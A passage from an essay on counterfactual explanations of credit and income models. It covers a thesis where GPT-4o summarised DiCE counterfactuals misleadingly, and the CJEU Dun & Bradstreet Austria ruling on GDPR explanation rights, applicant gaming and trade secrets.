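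In his main example, the explained model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. It predicted that a married, 41-year-old man with a school education would earn less. The man worked 30 hours a week in a blue-collar job for a private employer. DiCE supplied five changed cases for which the model made the opposite prediction.

| Everything that changed in the case | What GPT-4o concluded |
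|---|---|
| Professional-school degree, hours cut to 16 | More education raises income |
| Bachelor's degree, hours cut to 19 | More education raises income |
| Doctorate | More education raises income |
| Professional job, divorced | A professional job raises income, and so can divorce |
| Self-employed, female | Self-employment can raise income |

Only the doctorate changed the prediction by itself. GPT-4o still told the man that divorced people earn more "even with the same education and occupation", although the only divorced case also had a new occupation. It also suggested self-employment without mentioning that the self-employed case had a different sex as well. A program had correctly counted how many cases contained each change, but these separate counts did not show that the changes other than the doctorate came in pairs. The man would need to know that as much as the applicant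 who lacked both income and collateral would.

The closed loop didn't detect any of this. GPT-4o used its own advice to construct a self-employed professional with a bachelor's degree, and the model predicted a high income. None of the five cases combined these three changes. The run shows that they work together, but the advice presented them as separate steps. A man who only became self-employed would be relying on an untested claim.

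Over 100 cases, the rebuilt version was valid 72 to 93% of the time, depending on the prompt and the number of counterfactuals. The best result came from five counterfactuals and a prompt without a worked example. Fredes Cáceres takes the results as evidence that the explanations contain the information needed to change the prediction. That may be true, but GPT-4o could also have made up a high earner from what it knows about salaries, as models did when they proposed the biggest house on the grid. Between 10 and 27% of the rebuilt cases were already in the public dataset, so it may have remembered some of them. A fair comparison would give GPT-4o the same task with no advice, or with advice written for somebody else. If it succeeded just as often, the results would be very weak evidence that the explanations contain that information.

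In up to 28% of cases, a language model that had just summarised a set of counterfactuals could not use its own summary to produce a case that worked, and a human reader might well do worse.

The loop would be stricter if it tested each piece of advice separately. For the 41-year-old, a program could change only his employment to self-employed, then separately test the bachelor's degree, the professional job and the divorce. That takes four runs, and any step that fails on its own would have to appear in the text with the change it depends on. The 2025 guidelines for the heart-disease chatbot contain no such check of the final wording. Fredes Cáceres also describes a study that would show each person looking for a loan both a table of counterfactuals and a written explanation, but it was still under way when he submitted the thesis.

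### What the law asks for

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. According to the judgment, the agency told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score.

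The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of this kind. A Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what that requires in practice. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court added that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. Giving her an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough because neither is concise and intelligible, as A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out.

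That makes a tested counterfactual a good candidate for part of the explanation. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision Making and Trade Secrets* (2025) goes further and reads the judgment as meaning that such an account may suffice where profiling is involved. I would be careful with that reading, because the Court wants an applicant to know which data the lender used, and "Reduce your card debt to £3,600" doesn't tell her that the lender also used her address.

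The Court also wants the explanation to let people understand and challenge the decision, which is different from helping them get a better one next time. A court-appointed expert in CK's case listed date of birth, address and sex as examples of data that might have gone into her score. A system that searches only for changes she can make would leave out age and sex. If a man with the same data would have got the contract, she would never learn that, though she would need to know it to challenge the refusal. A lender should therefore run one search restricted to changes the applicant can make and another that may change anything, and label the results accordingly.

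CK's case also involved two companies, the agency that calculated a score and the operator that used it to make a decision. The commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* explains that, in an earlier case about a German loan, the CJEU held that producing a score can count as the automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In that case, an insufficient score almost always led to refusal, but a sufficient score might still not lead to approval, because the lender may have other conditions. Testing a change on the agency's score alone therefore leaves the operator's decision untested.

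Other laws require reasons but not counterfactuals. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act grants a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the decision's main elements, unless EU law already provides such a right. In the United States, Regulation B entitles refused credit applicants to the specific principal reasons, and a lender can't just say that they failed to reach the required score. A reason such as "card debt too high" doesn't tell the applicant how low the debt must be, or whether reducing it would be enough by itself.

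### Gaming and trade secrets

Lenders reasonably worry that if they give precise advice, people may change the number without changing the risk. An applicant could pay her card down to £3,600 the day before applying and run the debt up again the day after. Suppose the default rate is normally 4% among borrowers with that much debt, but 8% among those who reduce it only for the application. If the second group takes out a quarter of the loans, the overall default rate rises to 5%. The lender may then raise its threshold and refuse both groups, including people who spent a year paying off their debt.

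The risk that applicants will manipulate a model's inputs is mostly a reason to measure something harder to fake. If the model used average card debt over the past twelve months, paying it off for a day would hardly matter, but a year of real repayments would. A lender can also recommend changes that make repayment more likely, so that it benefits when applicants follow the advice. Some inputs will still be useful for prediction but easy to manipulate, and the lender has a real interest in keeping those secret.

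Its other concern is that the answers could reveal the model to competitors. Each minimal counterfactual is a point on the decision boundary. If the score is a weighted sum of ten inputs, ten suitable points are enough to work out the whole boundary. But an applicant normally gets only one point, and a lender can limit how many questions it answers. It can also round the target down to £3,500, as long as it tests the rounded figure. This asks slightly more of the applicant than necessary, but the advice is still valid and is less useful to a rival.

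Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK more than it already had. The CJEU ruled that a company that believes the information contains a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The Court also ruled that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret.

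That procedure could also help check whether £3,600 would really have been enough, which the applicant can't do herself because she has no access to the lender's model. To address a similar difficulty, the expert in Vienna wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the year around her own score, so that she could verify what the agency told her. The GDPR gives data protection authorities the power to obtain all the information they need for their work. If an authority used this power to have the changed application run again, it could find out whether the lender's letter was true.
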